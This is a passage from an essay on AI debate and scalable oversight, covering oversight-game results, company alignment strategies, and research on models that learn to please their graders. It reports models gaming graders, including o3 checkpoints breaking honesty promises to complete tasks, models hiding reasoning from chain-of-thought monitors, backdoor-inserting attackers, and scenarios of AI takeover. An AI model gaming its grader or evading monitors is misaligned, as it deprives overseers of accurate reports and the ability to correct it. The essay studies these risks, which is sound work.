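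More capable judges did better in debates on three of four datasets. More capable debaters had no consistent advantage over the judge, presumably because they were also arguing against each other. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped attackers more than it helped inspectors, mainly because stronger attackers produced more backdoors that worked, though they were no better at hiding them.

Engels and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 80% of the time, all three work only 51% of the time. The table gives their estimates for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

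| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from lines fitted to simplified games and the researchers prompted the models to deceive instead of training them to. Still, the results suggest that better models help debate only if the judge improves along with the debaters, and a human judge does not improve with each new generation of models.

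### A threshold or better experiments

Early debate experiments found no benefit, but several later ones did. The models improved enormously in between, but the experiments changed too, so the later results may not mean that the models had crossed a threshold. Four comparisons help to separate the two causes.

| Experiments compared | Who argued | What changed in the design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
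| Parrish and colleagues in 2022, Michael and colleagues in 2023 | People in both | Later judges saw only excerpts, and the debaters answered each other | No benefit, then a 10-point lead over consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues in 2023, Khan and colleagues in 2024 | GPT-4, then GPT-4-Turbo | The later study kept the most persuasive of sixteen arguments | No difference from consultancy, then a 10-point lead with human judges |
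| Five pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested in 2026 | Models of varying strength | Almost nothing | Gains of 14 to 16 points in three pairings, no clear change in two |
| Kenton and colleagues in 2026, without and with a word limit | The same model | The limit on the critic's length | The critic won almost every debate, then the judge stayed reliable |

AI progress cannot explain the first change, which involved no AI, or the last, in which the model stayed the same. The comparison by Elasky and colleagues suggests that AI progress did matter, because the models varied while the rules barely did. Both the model and the rules changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, so that step cannot separate their effects.

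Capable models therefore seem to have been necessary but not sufficient. Some design choices in Kenton and colleagues' training run, such as the word limit and letting the model write its own solutions, did not require a 2026 model. A team that had kept experimenting after 2023 might have found workable rules sooner, although it would have had a weaker judge.

### While people could still judge the work

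Google DeepMind's published plans suggest why no company made that effort a priority. Dragan, Shah and colleagues wrote in *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) that telling good answers from bad ones was "relatively easy now" but could become hard with more advanced systems. They mentioned debate as a way for AI systems to help if that happens.

The full plan is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It sets a demanding goal called amplified oversight, which is to give a model feedback as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons behind its output and had unlimited time to reflect. Shah and colleagues describe the plan as a research agenda with many open problems. They thought very powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they favoured safeguards that developers could quickly add to the existing training process. Debate fits that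 preference less well than a monitor does, because it turns training into a two-player contest.

OpenAI took a similarly gradual approach. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed to improve learning from human feedback, help people evaluate AI systems, and find out by experiment where these techniques fail. *How we think about safety and alignment* later favored learning from the release of successive systems "rather than just theoretical principles". It names scalable oversight as a focus, but its example of something that already works is AI-written critiques.

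In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, divided the alignment training in practical use into two main classes (*An Alien Mind*, Pachocki, 2026). In the first, a grader, usually an AI system, checks a model's behaviour against a written specification or "constitution" and rewards it accordingly. Pachocki considers this very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training did not cover. The second relies on what models absorb from the text they learn to predict, to which developers can add documents that encourage good behaviour. Anthropic has experimented with fictional stories and with documents about who its model Claude is, followed by a smaller set of chat transcripts. Pachocki warns that intense training on hard goals can undo the effect, because the model may learn to distort well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

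Debate could supply the grades in the first of these classes, but Pachocki does not mention it. Anthropic is still looking for new ways to supervise stronger models. Its agents have run experiments with labels from a weaker model, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that the weaker model stands in for people.

Staffing followed the same priorities. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work full time on what it calls iterative alignment, adjusting models by optimising their outputs. OpenAI's scalable alignment team had about seven people in a company of about 400 around the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to one estimate. The gap is large, although the figures come from different years and use loose categories.

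Even if these methods were not yet needed, human judgement was not always reliable. By 2024, Wen and colleagues had shown that RLHF could make people accept more wrong answers. But the products were still useful, and companies could correct many failures as they noticed them. This also helps explain why debate stayed immature. Finding good debate rules took trial and error, and a company has little reason to pay for that while a cheaper method produces models it can sell.

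### Models that learn to please the grader

The case for better oversight has since become stronger. A model that tries to satisfy its grader behaves just like one that tries to do the job, as long as the grader rewards good work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

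Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Neither set describes how AI models behave, so the copies have no example to imitate. If each copy then does what its documents say the grader rewards, its beliefs about the grader are driving its behaviour.

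Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
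|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap in the promise task grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Percentages bunch together near 0 and 100, so the researchers compared log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), for coding style. On that scale, the gap in the promise task grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

The coding-style tests covered choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved, behaviour changed comparatively little over training, so the growing sensitivity was mainly to the grader. In a separate experiment, teaching the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift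 towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These o3 versions are not the model that OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. But the experiment shows a risk of relying on a fallible grader. A model that tracks the grader's rewards this closely has an incentive to exploit any grading error it can identify. That makes debate more valuable, since it is designed to catch such errors.

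However, debate would not remove the underlying habit. It makes the judge harder to fool, but the model is still trying to satisfy the same judge, and a model that is honest because a critic is watching may behave differently when it believes nobody is watching. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about training in general: punishing a reward-seeking model for bad behaviour may only update its beliefs about what graders reward.

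Developers' main way of noticing this is also becoming less dependable. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki reports that this monitoring works less and less well in the company's evaluations, partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

### How long existing methods will last

Researchers disagree about whether this calls for new methods or better use of existing ones. In 2026 Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. By "break down" he means that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

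He worries that many methods would fail for the same reason. Efforts to shape what models learn would fail if very capable models end up gaming their training however developers arrange it. Monitoring would fail once people could no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone pointed it out. Debate has the same limit, since a critic is useful only while the judge can recognise a real flaw that the critic names. Debate might delay the point at which judges lose that ability, but it would probably fail once they did.

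Christiano still sees danger in the other 70–80%. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI will take over anyway because developers implement them badly. He also thinks developers could push these methods much further than they have, and calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like the Alignment Research Center's.

A critic who replied to Christiano argued that current models already fail to do what people intend, so it is strange to ask whether today's techniques will keep working. The critic described most of what companies call alignment as ordinary reinforcement learning in environments loosely associated with good behaviour, and said supervision was so poor that companies took weeks to notice their models hacking outside firms. Christiano answered that he does count adjusting training environments and running simple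 monitors as existing methods. The critic thought it possible, but very unlikely, that such adjustments would be enough to align a superintelligence.

Both of them consider current practice inadequate, and other evidence supports this. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models. It matters because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide what it is really doing. In December 2025, the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment. According to the interview summary, Shah thinks implementing safety work within a company's competing constraints is harder than working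 out what to do.

If that is right, debate faces an obstacle that more research will not remove. To use debate, a company that struggles to keep one kind of text away from its reward function would have to run a balanced contest between two players and watch for a critic that has learned to sway the judge.

### What the researchers were trying to build

Some of the people behind the proposals did not think they were designing something for a company to install. In 2021 Christiano still described amplification as a research direction rather than an algorithm. Looking back in 2026, he thought the programme he had set out ten years earlier had focused too much on new methods and too little on scientific understanding. He attributed this largely to the scope of the original essay, but said he had also underrated scientific understanding at the time. He now thinks work on that understanding should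 make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for the most promising new methods.

Researchers at OpenAI were interested in building these methods, and they tested debate with people for months and trained GPT-3 to summarise books. At Google DeepMind, by contrast, Shah and Farquhar (2026) recall in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team used to favour conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligent systems. The team stayed away from the current priorities of Gemini, the company's main family of models, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. This kept some of the people best placed to bring debate into a product away from product work for years.

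The team has since changed its mind. It now expects near-future models to speed up AI research, and thinks progress in aligning today's models has a good chance of carrying over to those later models. Its members have helped put misuse detectors into Gemini and monitoring systems into agents that Google uses internally. Most of its work on oversight now consists of experiments with debate, including the training run that Kenton and colleagues published a month after the summary. Shah and Farquhar report no use of debate in production.
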